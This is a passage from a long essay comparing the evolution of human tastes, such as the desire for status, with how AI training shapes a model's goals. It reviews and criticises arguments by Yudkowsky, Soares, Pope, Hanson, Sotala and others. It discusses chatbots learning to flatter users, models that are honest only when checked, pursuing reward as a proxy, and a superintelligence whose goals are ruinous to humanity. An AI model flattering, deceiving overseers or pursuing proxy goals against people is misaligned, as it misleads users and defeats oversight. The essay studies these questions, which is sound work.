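Other models examine the effects of caring about rank, or explain how people could act as if they cared about it without having a taste for it. Robson, in work from 1992 that he summarises in the 2001 article, assumed that people care about relative wealth and asked how this would affect gambling. An earlier theory by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had implied that people with middle incomes would take large fair gambles, which would eventually empty the middle class. In Robson's model, a society whose members care about rank can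 keep its middle class without anyone wanting to gamble. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proposed a model in which people care about relative wealth only because it affects whom they can marry. They have no taste for rank, but until they marry they behave as if they did.

A taste for rank might also help a person because rivals know about it. If everyone can see that a man hates to lose, they may give way to him. But someone who only pretended to have the taste would do better still, a difficulty that the lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* raise for all such accounts. The problem of honest signals therefore applies to motives too. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude that selection favours pure material self-interest only where preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Ancestral groups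 were probably small, and their members knew one another well, so selection could have favoured a taste for rank, but equally generosity or spite.

Robson wrote in 2001 that nobody had given a definitive account of how a concern with status evolved. Later models have added possible explanations without showing which is true.

### Whether the models explain too much

A theory that can explain almost any taste doesn't provide much evidence for a particular one. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, rejecting gives a one-half chance of success, and the chance from accepting is equally likely to be anywhere from 3/8 to 3/4. The best taste is +3/8, a strong liking for accepting. If the range moves down by one-eighth, to between 1/4 and 5/8, the best taste becomes −3/8, an equally strong dislike. Nobody can estimate to within an eighth how much people benefited from seeking rank 50,000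 years ago. A theorist who knows that people like status can therefore choose numbers that produce the liking, and could just as easily choose numbers that produce an aversion.

Samuelson and Swinkels predict that inborn fear will be strongest where people can't safely discover their mistakes. A man who wrongly thinks a swamp is free of deadly snakes may not find out until one kills him, whereas a poisonous mushroom will usually only make him ill, and he can then avoid that kind. This would explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms, even if mushrooms are more dangerous. The corresponding prediction for status is that people should have the strongest inborn desire for the kinds of rank whose benefits are hardest to learn about. Testing this would require measuring how well people in small societies can predict what respect will bring them.

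Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with local conditions, usually treat people as if they maximized fitness and leave the motives aside, as biologists often do with other animals. They might therefore question whether anyone needs a theory of tastes. Rayo and Robson's result helps to explain why their approach works. In the conditions that shaped the taste, a person with the right built-in taste makes exactly the choices that a fitness maximizer with the same information would make. Their choices differ when conditions change faster than selection can respond, and Rayo and Robson cite the fall in birth rates as an example.

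Culture is a more serious difficulty. In the models, what earns status can be local information that each person learns, but people's motives may also change within their lifetimes. *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects* (Witt, 2016) argues that as people grow richer and consume more, the motives behind their consumption change, along with their preferences.

People might also learn to like admiration. Rayo and Robson distinguish things people want as ends, such as food, from those they want as means, such as money. People are so used to money as a means that they respond to it almost automatically, though nobody supposes that selection produced a specific taste for banknotes. Similarly, a child who finds that admired people get more food, help and affection might come to enjoy admiration without having inherited a particular taste for it.

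Rayo and Becker point out that comparison with peers appears in young children and in every known culture, which is evidence for an inherited taste. But the taste could also be learned, since admiration is useful in every culture and children discover this early. Stronger evidence would be that people learn to enjoy admiration more readily than other equally useful things. Researchers have found such a difference for fear. Monkeys that see another monkey frightened by a snake quickly learn to fear snakes, but it is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way.

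### How far genes explain the man with the watch

If selection produced a taste for admiration, genes explain why the man enjoys his colleagues' respect without needing a further reason, and why learning that it won't bring him more children doesn't end the enjoyment. On these models, the taste evolved because his ancestors couldn't work out how respect affected their reproduction. A taste that depended on their seeing the connection would have been of little use to them.

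Genes don't explain his wish for a watch in the same way, because he had to learn that a watch would earn him respect. He may also have learned to enjoy admiration because it kept bringing him other things he liked. In that case, genes explain his wish for status only as they explain his wish for money, by giving him more basic tastes and a general ability to learn.

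## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI

Natural selection favoured gene variants that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who enjoy respect whether or not it brings them children, such as a man whose watch impresses his colleagues. Some AI researchers think training could similarly reward a system for one thing and produce a system that pursues another. They consider this dangerous because such a system might one day be far more capable than people.

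### How the argument developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the idea from evolutionary psychology. His 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* applied Tooby and Cosmides's distinction to ice cream. Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any food our ancestors could find, so people crave it even where extra calories harm them. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same year, Yudkowsky asked why selection would produce brains that invent condoms, since creatures that cared only about inclusive fitness would have sex only to reproduce. The psychologist Steven Pinker had raised the same puzzle about contraception, adoption and celibacy in *Against Nature*.

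In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for the AI version of the problem. They considered training that produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach a goal, much as selection produced humans who make plans. They used "inner alignment" for the question of whether that system's own goals match the objective it was trained on. In 2022 Nate Soares, the institute's president, described a "sharp left turn", in which he expected an AI system's abilities to extend rapidly to many new tasks while whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable did not. He compared this to humans, whose abilities spread far beyond foraging but who did not come to care about inclusive fitness. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the comparison, partly because of how humans pass on what they learn.

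Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument most fully in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in an online supplement. The "It" in the title is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they conclude that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds one with methods even remotely like today's.

### Squirrels, sweeteners and flattery

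The supplement's chapter *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* begins with squirrels. Many of their ancestors starved in winter, and those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often. Over time this produced squirrels with a compulsion to hoard. A squirrel doesn't know that hoarding helps its genes spread, and may not even know that hoarding will provide food later.

A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, and might hide them better that way. The few studies on the subject suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them. But such a plan requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and how they are connected, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had such a brain. Beavers have a similarly shallow instinct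 to plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore a leak in plain view if an experimenter has made it silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain human tastes in the same way. For people to want nutritious food as such, genes would have had to build in a concept of health, knowledge of which flavours go with healthy food, and a link from that knowledge to desire. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was much easier. Sweetness became a proxy, something that correlated with evolutionary success and that people pursue for its own sake. While sweet things were mostly fruit and honey, pursuing sweetness differed little in practice from pursuing nutritious food. Then people invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described this as a small difference that became a big one when people's technology improved.

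The main AI example in the supplement is flattery. Chatbots often received better scores in training when they flattered the user, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that some chatbots acquired a basic impulse to flatter, comparable to the squirrel's impulse to hoard. A chatbot that wanted to improve people's lives would praise them when that would help, but one with an impulse to flatter may also praise the delusions of a user who is close to psychosis.

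Their second explanation doesn't depend on shallow impulses. The training data may fit "do what really helps" and "do what makes people say you helped" equally well, so even a system that plans carefully could learn the wrong goal. This explanation is more convincing than the first. Squirrels evolved an instinct because they couldn't understand winter, and in Samuelson and Swinkels's model a taste is useful only because it makes up for something the individual doesn't understand. A chatbot, by contrast, has learned a great deal about people from text before anyone scores its answers. But knowing the difference between pleasing people and helping them won't stop it from learning to please them if that scores well.

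### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Training, like selection, favours systems for what they do in the situations they meet, whatever their motives.
2. More than one motive can produce the favoured behaviour in those situations.
3. The motive that results is usually one that the process could produce easily, and it is usually a proxy.
4. A more capable system with more options will find ways to satisfy the proxy that no longer serve the original purpose.
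5. Developers can't foresee which proxies will result or how a powerful system will satisfy them, and can't correct their mistakes in time.
6. If a system had enough power to reshape the world, very few of the goals it might have would lead it to keep people alive and well.

People use this argument to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a selected system can have goals other than the criterion it was selected by. This claim needs only premises 1 and 2, and a single example is enough to prove it. Humans are one, since a couple who use contraception to enjoy sex without having a child aren't pursuing inclusive fitness.

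The stronger claim that such a mismatch is likely also requires premise 3. Claiming that the mismatch would have serious effects requires premise 4 as well. The human case provides one example of a mismatch and a plausible account of how it came about.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim, that nobody can foresee the goals of AI systems and that those goals will be ruinous. This claim needs all six premises. Human history has some bearing on whether the goals are foreseeable, but very little on whether they would be ruinous. Natural selection isn't a person or a community, so it could not suffer when humans began to use contraception.

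### What the peacock's tail adds

The book also uses the peacock's tail as an example. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the tail seems to work against the goal of survival, because it makes the bird easier for predators to see and makes escape harder. The evidence for both effects is mixed. More importantly, selection favours survival only insofar as it aids reproduction, and both the tail and the peahen's preference for it can aid reproduction, even in Fisher's runaway process. The tail is therefore a poor example of a goal that diverged from what selection favoured.

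Sexual selection shows better than the taste for sweetness how hard the results of selection can be to foresee. Honey contains the same energy whoever eats it, so someone who understood chemistry and human bodies could work out that a taste for sweetness would be useful. But a long tail brings a male more matings only if females like long tails. *Sexual selection as a mesa optimizer* quotes Darwin's view that female birds could transform males by choosing the most beautiful "according to their standard of beauty". In *Mate Choice as Selective Breeding*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams likewise treats human mate preferences as causes of evolution as well as products of it.

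Predicting the tail would therefore require knowing what the females preferred, and their preferences were evolving too. In Lande's model, many combinations of tail and preference are in balance, so two populations with the same food and predators could end up with different tails because their females started with different preferences.

People's approval helps to determine which chatbot answers training favours, much as peahens' choices help to determine which peacocks breed. If people like praise, training will favour it. The theory of honest signals suggests that approval is a good guide to helpfulness only if it is harder to win with a bad answer than with a good one. Flattery doesn't meet this condition, because a chatbot can add praise to a useless answer as easily as to a useful one.

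### Whether the human case is evidence about AI

Some AI researchers who share the worry doubt that evolution adds anything to the case for it. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions truthfully, but can only score questions whose answers they know. A system that always told the truth would score perfectly, but so would one that told the truth only when the developers could check. This is a reason for concern that doesn't depend on any facts about humans.

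They also ask what we would have concluded if humans had turned out differently. Imagine that people cared only about inclusive fitness and used every new technology to increase it, however much this harmed anyone unrelated to them. That would suggest that a powerful selection process produces agents that single-mindedly pursue what they were selected for. A system trained on people's approval might then pursue approval by any means, which is at least as alarming as a system that pursues some odd proxy. But the way humans actually turned out can't be evidence of danger if the opposite outcome would have been evidence of as much danger or more.

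This objection is right about the overall level of danger, but the human case still helps with a narrower question. Humans are a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces a desire for it, so we can't just assume that the simplest goal that fits an AI's training will be the one its developers intended.

Human evolution is a single case, so it is weak evidence about how often a mind ends up wanting what it was selected for. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, Doomimir relies on human evolution because it is the only known case in which an outer process of selection produced a general intelligence. Eight billion people don't count as separate cases, because they inherited their motives from the same ancestors. Squirrels and beavers don't add much either, since they could never have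 understood inclusive fitness well enough to want it.

Animal breeding has also produced both intended and unintended results. Simplicia points out that people have bred loyal dogs. Doomimir answers that when farmers bred the hens that laid the most eggs in their coop, they got more aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less.

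Simplicia also questions whether inclusive fitness is the right description of what selection favoured in humans. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows they choose leave the most calves. By the same standard, selection favoured humans who mated, hunted, gathered, found allies and avoided disease, and people want many of these things. On that description, the desire for respect is close to what selection favoured.

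The point is fair, but developers still have a problem. Suppose a company wants a helpful system, rewards answers that users approve of, and gets a system that seeks approval. The company would not have the system it wanted, even though we could say that training worked because it produced the approval-seeking it favoured.

### Whether people have really abandoned what selection favoured

Other critics think humans are a case of successful alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. It argues that if a failure of inner alignment led to complete failure by that standard, humans should have scored close to zero, but they are one of the most successful large animals ever. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* accepts that a selected system might do what you want only while circumstances stay the same. It still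 finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection", at least if selection means a tendency to favour whatever keeps existing.

The size of the human population is weaker evidence than it looks. Selection among humans depends on how well some genetic variants do compared with others, and a rise in the total number of people needn't favour any of them. The population also grew largely because people pursued things they already wanted, such as food, safety and living children. Once contraception let people choose how many children to have, many had small families, including some who could have afforded large ones.

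Still, most people love their children, and that is close to what selection favoured. Doomimir tries to separate the two by asking why people would bother to keep their DNA if they could move their minds out of their bodies and into some better medium. Most parents would probably care more about whether their children were happy than whether they still had DNA. This shows that love for one's children isn't a desire to copy DNA, but also that circumstances must be very unusual before that love no longer helps to copy DNA at all.

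Some other motives have carried over to modern life reasonably well. Ancestral humans who killed at random risked death or exile, and most people today find it very hard to kill. A minority hardly feel this aversion, and it seems weaker when the method is unlike anything our ancestors had, such as a drone rather than a rock. An AI system with an equally imperfect aversion to harming people would worry anyone who planned to give it great power, but it would be much better than a system with no aversion.

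Pessimists can answer that humans have had modern technology for only a short time, and that the gap will widen as people gain more control over their bodies and surroundings. That may be true, but it is a forecast about humans, so it can't serve as evidence from human history.

### Whether the goals would be ruinous

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI systems to hate people. According to AI Frontiers, they compare the threat to the one orangutans face from people, who destroy the apes' forests because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they can predict the result without knowing a system's goals, just as someone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

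That prediction depends on how small a share of the possible goals would be good for people, and on how much training narrows the possibilities. Doomimir supposes that a future people could survive requires developers to get 100 bits of a system's goals right. Each bit halves the number of goals that qualify, so a goal chosen at random would qualify with a probability of

2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³⁰

But training doesn't choose goals at random. If it reliably supplied 90 of the 100 bits, the chance would be 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If people could survive with only 20 bits right and training supplied 19 of them, the chance would be 1 in 2. Doomimir thinks that current methods supply a few bits at most. Simplicia thinks that fewer bits may need to be right than he assumes, because a future only roughly like the one people hoped for could still be good. We can't work out from human evolution how many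 bits need to be right or how many training supplies.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a separate reason to think that good goals are rare. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, they guess at how humans came to feel sympathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of someone else's. The imagined feelings weren't fully separate from their own, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI system can't take this shortcut, because it starts with neither a body nor a brain like ours. Accidents of culture later shaped human values too. Yudkowsky and Soares think, for example, that the Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end slavery.

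*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that an intelligent system could manage without other human motives, such as curiosity. A person who hears a strange squawk from the bathroom gets curious and goes to look. A machine could look because it estimated that the information might be useful. Unless it already valued curiosity, it would have no reason to make itself feel curious.

These arguments are good objections to the view that every intelligent being must become kind. They don't show that training is unlikely to produce kindness, because an AI system could acquire it in a different way from our ancestors. A language model learns from what people have written, including a great deal about sympathy, and developers can reward it for acting kindly. Speculation about early humans can't tell us whether this training produces real concern for people or only the appearance of it.

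In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to our descendants, who will change through selection and through what they learn. The same reasoning would imply that we can't predict what they will want, that we should expect them to kill the people who haven't changed if they become much more powerful than them, and that we should therefore prevent any such descendants from existing. Some people replied that AI will change faster. Hanson answered that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about speed measured by a clock.

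The account of sympathy in the supplement suggests a better reply. Our grandchildren will have brains much like ours, so whatever makes us wince at a stranger's pain will probably make them wince too. An AI system doesn't inherit a human brain. But this reply works only for descendants whose brains stay similar to ours. If people altered their brains heavily over thousands of years, Hanson's comparison would apply, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to be as pessimistic about those descendants as they are about AI, or explain the difference.

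Hanson also doubts that people can influence an AI system only at the beginning. They might have a long period in which to observe how systems behave and reward or discourage that behavior. If so, developers could get many goals wrong at first without disaster.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen them

Yudkowsky gives the example of aliens who study early humans and learn that they need energy and salt. The aliens might predict that humans would one day love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people eat ice cream instead. The aliens would be wrong about the dish but right that people would want fat and sugar. Whether that counts as a successful prediction depends on how much detail one needs.

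Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay, argued that errors like those in the food and contraception examples were predictable. Any creature with limited abilities needs ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. These detectors can check only a few features, and selection tunes them to distinctions that mattered in the past. We should therefore expect new things that share those features, such as sucralose, to set them off. If developers can predict similar errors in AI systems, they may be able to prevent them, or keep the systems out of situations where the errors would do harm.

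Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism. Lieder's model might imply that some errors are very likely, but not which ones, and Grunewald doubted this would be much help to someone trying to build a safe system.

Flattery by chatbots counts against the claim that AI goals are unforeseeable. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say theorists had predicted for decades that systems would learn to win approval instead of doing what is good for people. Flattery, their best AI example, supports the claim that proxies are likely, but it also shows that people can sometimes identify a proxy in advance. Companies still released chatbots that flattered people, so foreseeing the problem didn't prevent it.

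On a more careful reading, the book uses human evolution and the AI examples only to illustrate that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well. That would justify caution, but if developers could see every complication early and fix it easily, only careless developers would cause a disaster. The prediction that everyone will die rests on the further claims that some complications are hard to detect or fix, and that others will appear only after a system has thought about its own goals, changed itself or built new systems.

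This reading makes the argument more coherent, although many readers of the book probably thought it relied more on the comparison with evolution. It also means that critics can't refute the whole argument by listing differences between evolution and training, and that the example of the man with the watch can't support the argument's most alarming steps. His desire for admiration shows that selection can produce a motive that no longer serves reproduction, but we can't infer from it whether developers will notice such a motive in an AI system while they can still change it.

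## How far AI training resembles natural selection

The more closely training resembles natural selection, the more we can learn from human history about which motives training will produce, beyond the fact that it could produce the wrong ones. The two are most alike mathematically, because both make many small changes that tend to improve a score.

### Two equations for climbing a slope

Lande's model of the peacock's tail applies a more general equation, which he worked out in the 1970s, for how selection changes a trait:

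change in average trait = G × slope of ln W̄

W̄ is mean fitness, the average number of offspring in the population. The slope of its natural logarithm, ln W̄, is the proportional change in mean fitness for each unit by which the average trait rises. G is the genetic variance of the trait, as before. The rule for gradient descent, written in the same form, is

change in weight = −η × slope of L

L is the measured error, and η (eta) is the step size. The minus sign is there because training lowers the error, while selection raises fitness.

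Suppose moths vary in darkness, G is 0.5, and mean fitness rises at a rate of 20 per cent per unit of darkness. The average moth in the next generation will be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 units darker. In the same way, if a network's error falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in a weight, and the step size is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1.

With several traits, G becomes a table that also records how strongly different traits are inherited together. Suppose darkness and wing length each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and only darkness affects fitness, with a slope of 0.2. Darkness then rises by 0.2, and wing length rises by 0.1 even though longer wings bring no advantage. The peahen's preference grows in the same way in Lande's model. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, would not change a weight if changing it made no difference to the error.

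Lande's equation holds in a large population if the trait follows a bell curve and each animal's fitness depends only on its own traits. A simpler model shows how selection can follow a slope that no animal calculates. Imagine that each mutation moves a trait up or down by 0.01, and that fitness rises by 2 for each unit of the trait. An upward mutant is 0.02 fitter than its parent and a downward mutant 0.02 less fit. If upward mutants replace the parent type 52 per cent of the time and downward mutants 48 per cent, the average change per mutation is

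½ × 0.52 × 0.01 − ½ × 0.48 × 0.01 = 0.0002

On a slope twice as steep, the percentages would be 54 and 46, and the average change would double. With many traits, mutations that don't affect fitness cancel out, so on average the population moves in the steepest uphill direction.

This model matches gradient descent only if traits vary continuously, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the relation between traits and fitness stays fixed. Each mutation must also spread or disappear before the next one arises, or genes must mix so freely that mutations don't affect one another's chances of spreading. Real populations don't fully meet any of these conditions.

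The match is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. In the simple model, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any process that tries small random changes and tends to keep the improvements will follow it on average. The two processes also differ in their randomness, because gradient descent estimates the slope from a small sample of text, whereas selection depends on which mutations arise and which animals happen to survive. These differences can affect which of several good solutions a process finds. This matters for goals because two motives that produce the same behaviour have the same fitness, so the slope doesn't favour either.

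### When success depends on everyone else

Contests of display break one of these conditions. Suppose that a male with a display of size x, in a population where the average is x̄, has a fitness given by

ln w = 0.2(x − x̄) − 0.05x²

A male gains fitness by outdoing his rivals, but loses more fitness the larger his display is. For an average male, a slightly larger display changes ln w at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1x̄, so displays keep growing until x̄ reaches 2. But the average male's display is no larger than average, so he gets the loss without the gain. If we ignore the differences between males, ln w for the population falls from 0 to −0.2, so mean fitness drops by about 18 per cent. If the population had evolved in whichever direction raised mean fitness, it would have had no displays.

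In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), the writer Kaj Sotala gives an example from a textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and weaken their neighbours by shading them. Trees spread until nearly every plant is a tree, which is shaded by other trees and uses energy to grow its trunk that a bush would use to grow fruit. The trees then have fewer offspring on average than the bushes had.

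In the other case, selection runs in a cycle. Bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote kill their competitors and take over. Once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too. When no bacterium has the antidote, making the poison is an advantage again.

A commenter on Sotala's essay answered that some AI training is just like this. The Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents earns rewards at first, but not once every version has learned the defence. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was still rewarded for winning throughout, while the bacteria were selected first for making a poison and then for not making it. The commenter was not persuaded, because bacteria can be described as always being selected for surviving and reproducing, just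 as AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning.

The commenter has the stronger argument, but it covers only part of AI training. A language model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text has a fixed loss surface. The surface shifts during training when models compete with one another, or when a model's grader keeps changing in response to its answers.

### A genome that builds a learner

The human genome has about three billion letters. An adult brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, each with roughly a thousand connections, so the genome can't specify the connections one by one. Genes build a brain that learns, and a system of pleasures and pains that steers the learning. If a brain adjusted itself only twice a second, it would do so about 1.3 billion times in 20 years. Selection would then act on the result through the number of children that person had, whereas AI training changes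 the very network that people will later use.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that human motives are weak evidence about AI. Perhaps no genome of reasonable size could reliably make adults want something as abstract as inclusive fitness, whatever they learned while growing up. If so, selection's failure to find one is weak evidence of how hard it is to find suitable weights for a network. Developers would face a comparable task only if they chose a network's layout and training settings and then had no further control over what it learned.

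Developers sometimes let a program try many settings and keep whichever work best, which looks more like selection. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, finds it plausible that such searches will help to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). He doesn't think this would make evolution a good analogy, because people would still design most of the learning method inside the search and could read it. However, a network's goals depend on what it has learned, which is much harder to read than the learning method.

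Defenders of the comparison can also point out that nobody writes a goal directly into the weights. Training changes a weight because the change improves the output, and the network's resulting goals depend on how billions of weights work together. Like natural selection, training can also produce something that learns, since a model working on a long task takes in new information and revises its plans while its weights stay the same.

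### How much feedback each process gives

Selection gives very little information about any particular decision. A man makes thousands of choices, and the number of his surviving children doesn't reveal which choices helped. A language model learning to predict text has an error for every word, and the gradient, computed with calculus, shows how each weight contributed to it. A random change to a network with a billion weights would typically capture only about 1/30,000 of the improvement from a gradient step of the same size, because a random direction in n dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√n along the best direction. Populations partly make up for this by testing many variants at once.

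Reinforcement learning narrows the gap. A model may take hundreds of steps to repair a program and then get one score for the whole attempt. In a simple version of the method, the update after an action is

change in weights = η × R × (direction that makes the action more probable)

where R is the reward that followed. If R is 2, the weights move twice as far as if R were 1, and if R is 0 they don't move. As a commenter on Sotala's essay pointed out, the reward here only multiplies the size of the step. It measures how strongly training reinforces what the model did, much as fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Nothing in the equation requires the model to know about R or care about it.

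The AI researcher Alex Turner made the same argument under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target." The essayist gwern dismissed it as a minor point about methods with no built-in planning for reward. A system that can plan could work out what earns reward and aim for that, even though the update rule doesn't require it. The equation therefore allows a model to pursue reward but doesn't make that the expected result. Only experiments on trained models can show how often it happens.

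### Concepts that a motive can attach to

No human had the concept of inclusive fitness until Hamilton defined it in the 1960s, so no gene could have spread among our ancestors by making them want it. Language models, however, learn what people value from the text they are trained on. Pope relies on this difference in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, according to a summary of it. If a network already represents honesty or kindness, training only has to connect the concept to the network's behaviour, whereas selection would have had to produce the concept as well.

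Gwern gives the best reply, which is that people have had the concept of fitness for decades, and understanding it hasn't made them want it. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children, and these men are unusual only in wanting so many. A man with two children who fathered 200 more by donating sperm would have 101 times as many as before. Many men know this and could do it with less effort than they put into a video game, but hardly any do.

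Sotala answered that selection never favoured donating sperm because our ancestors had no sperm banks. That explains why men don't donate, but it doesn't answer gwern's point about understanding. A better answer is that understanding and motives develop in a different order in humans and language models. By the time a man learns what fitness is, he has most of his motives, and his brain doesn't reward him for acting on the new idea, whereas a language model learns about human values first and developers then reward it for acting on them. Men's failure to donate shows that understanding a criterion isn't enough to make someone adopt it, but not what would happen if he were also rewarded each time he served it.

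But even if a model has the concept of helping users, the reward could strengthen the concept of scoring well instead, because the two may go together throughout training.

### Choosing the examples and trying again

Our ancestors never came across ice cream, so selection had no chance to act against a craving for it. In the same summary, Pope also replies to Yudkowsky that developers can invent situations a model hasn't met and penalise what it does wrong. They can choose cases in which the intended goal and the most likely proxy lead to different behaviour, such as when a user has a terrible business plan and wants to hear that it is brilliant. Natural selection involved no such tests, and it couldn't start again when a motive turned out badly.

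AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is optimistic about several such tools. They include adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

These advantages are real, but they apply only to faults that someone can detect. A tiger's coat is bright orange to us, but the deer it hunts can't tell orange from green, so the coat hides the tiger well from them. Selection through the deer's eyes had no effect on how conspicuous the coat would be to an animal with better colour vision. Similarly, a model could pass every test and still differ from what its developers wanted in some way that none of the tests measured.

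Training is less arbitrary than the tiger example suggests, because gradient descent doesn't pick at random among all the networks that pass the tests. It seems to favour simple patterns over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, and networks from separate training runs are often surprisingly alike. This makes the results more predictable, but not necessarily what developers intended. Image classifiers, for instance, often rely on patterns that help identify the object in a picture but mean nothing to people. Developers who want a system to learn a particular goal need to know whether it is the simplest one that fits the training, and at present they often can't tell.

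### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala rejects a premise of the comparison by denying that selection optimized humans for fitness at all. His objection resembles Simplicia's point about cows bred for milk, but he adds a numerical example in which a breeder selects for light colour among 100 moths. A single gene has a light version and a dark one, and 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps the moths that look light enough, which are all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third.

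| Moths | At the start | Kept for breeding | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 45. The dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60 per cent to 67.5 per cent. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured it.

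The calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. In England, birds ate mostly dark moths until soot blackened the trees, then mostly light ones, then mostly dark ones again when the air got cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection favours particular traits, which change with circumstances, and that we should ask whether people still want what it favoured. He thinks they mostly do. If an AI system likewise kept wanting what its training favoured, a developer who kept rewarding the same thing would have less to fear than Yudkowsky suggests.

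The commenter who brought up AlphaGo objected that the traits aren't chosen at random. A breeder can toss a coin to pick a colour and then breed moths of that colour. In the wild, the environment determines which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour becomes more common. We can therefore predict which colour will spread if we know which one helps moths survive and reproduce, but not from "light" or "dark" alone. Another commenter saw the same kind of shifting target in AI training, where each step lowers the error only on the current small batch of data. If we can still say that training has a single objective, we can say the same of selection.

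Both replies are sound, so the disagreement seems to be partly about how much detail a description should include. Selection can be described in detail, as favouring a taste for sweetness and a desire for respect, or broadly, as favouring inclusive fitness. Training can likewise be described as favouring whatever improves the output on the current batch, or as favouring a low error over all the data. Comparing a detailed description of one with a broad description of the other can make the two look as similar or as different as one likes.

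Sotala's evidence about children is more informative. Foragers limited their families long before contraception existed, often by killing or neglecting newborns, whereas Yudkowsky treats contraception as the invention that separated people's desires from reproduction. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom young children are a burden on the move, have had smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala infers that selection gave people several desires, including one for children, and a way of weighing them according to circumstances. A 2022 survey found that 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, so most people still have the desire.

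gwern replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. Another commenter noted that foragers had enough children to replace themselves, which people in many rich countries no longer do. These replies show that contraception greatly reduced births, which is compatible with Sotala's claim that it did so without changing what people want.

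Sotala came to distinguish a weak form of the argument from evolution, which he accepts, from a strong form, which he rejects. The weak form says that a motive can outlast its original purpose. The strong form adds that we should expect an AI system's behaviour to depart unrecognisably from its intended goal. He thinks human history is evidence against the strong form, because people today still pursue much the same things as their ancestors did.

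The commenter answered that abstract motives can produce drastically new behaviour without changing. The drive to breathe specifies exactly what to do, but curiosity and the fear of death leave the means open. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people worked out how, set up international bodies to coordinate the work and wiped out smallpox, driven by motives that humans had always had. An AI system's motives might similarly lead to harmless behaviour until the system found a way to do something quite different.

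Sotala thought that people in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox and cheered for it. If an AI system extended its motives to new situations in that way, we would probably be happy with the result. But ancient people would have cheered because they, too, hated disease. Developers would recognise and welcome what an AI system did with its new powers only if it shared their motives, and whether it would share them is what is in dispute.

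### Breeding, lifetimes and brains

Because the comparison with natural selection is so loose, several researchers have proposed other analogies, which differ in what corresponds to the developers and what corresponds to the AI system.

| Comparison | In place of the developers | In place of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | nobody | inherited human motives |
| Breeding | the breeder | an animal's temperament |
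| Learning in one lifetime | inherited pleasures and pains | an adult's values |
| Genes and brains | genes | the brain |

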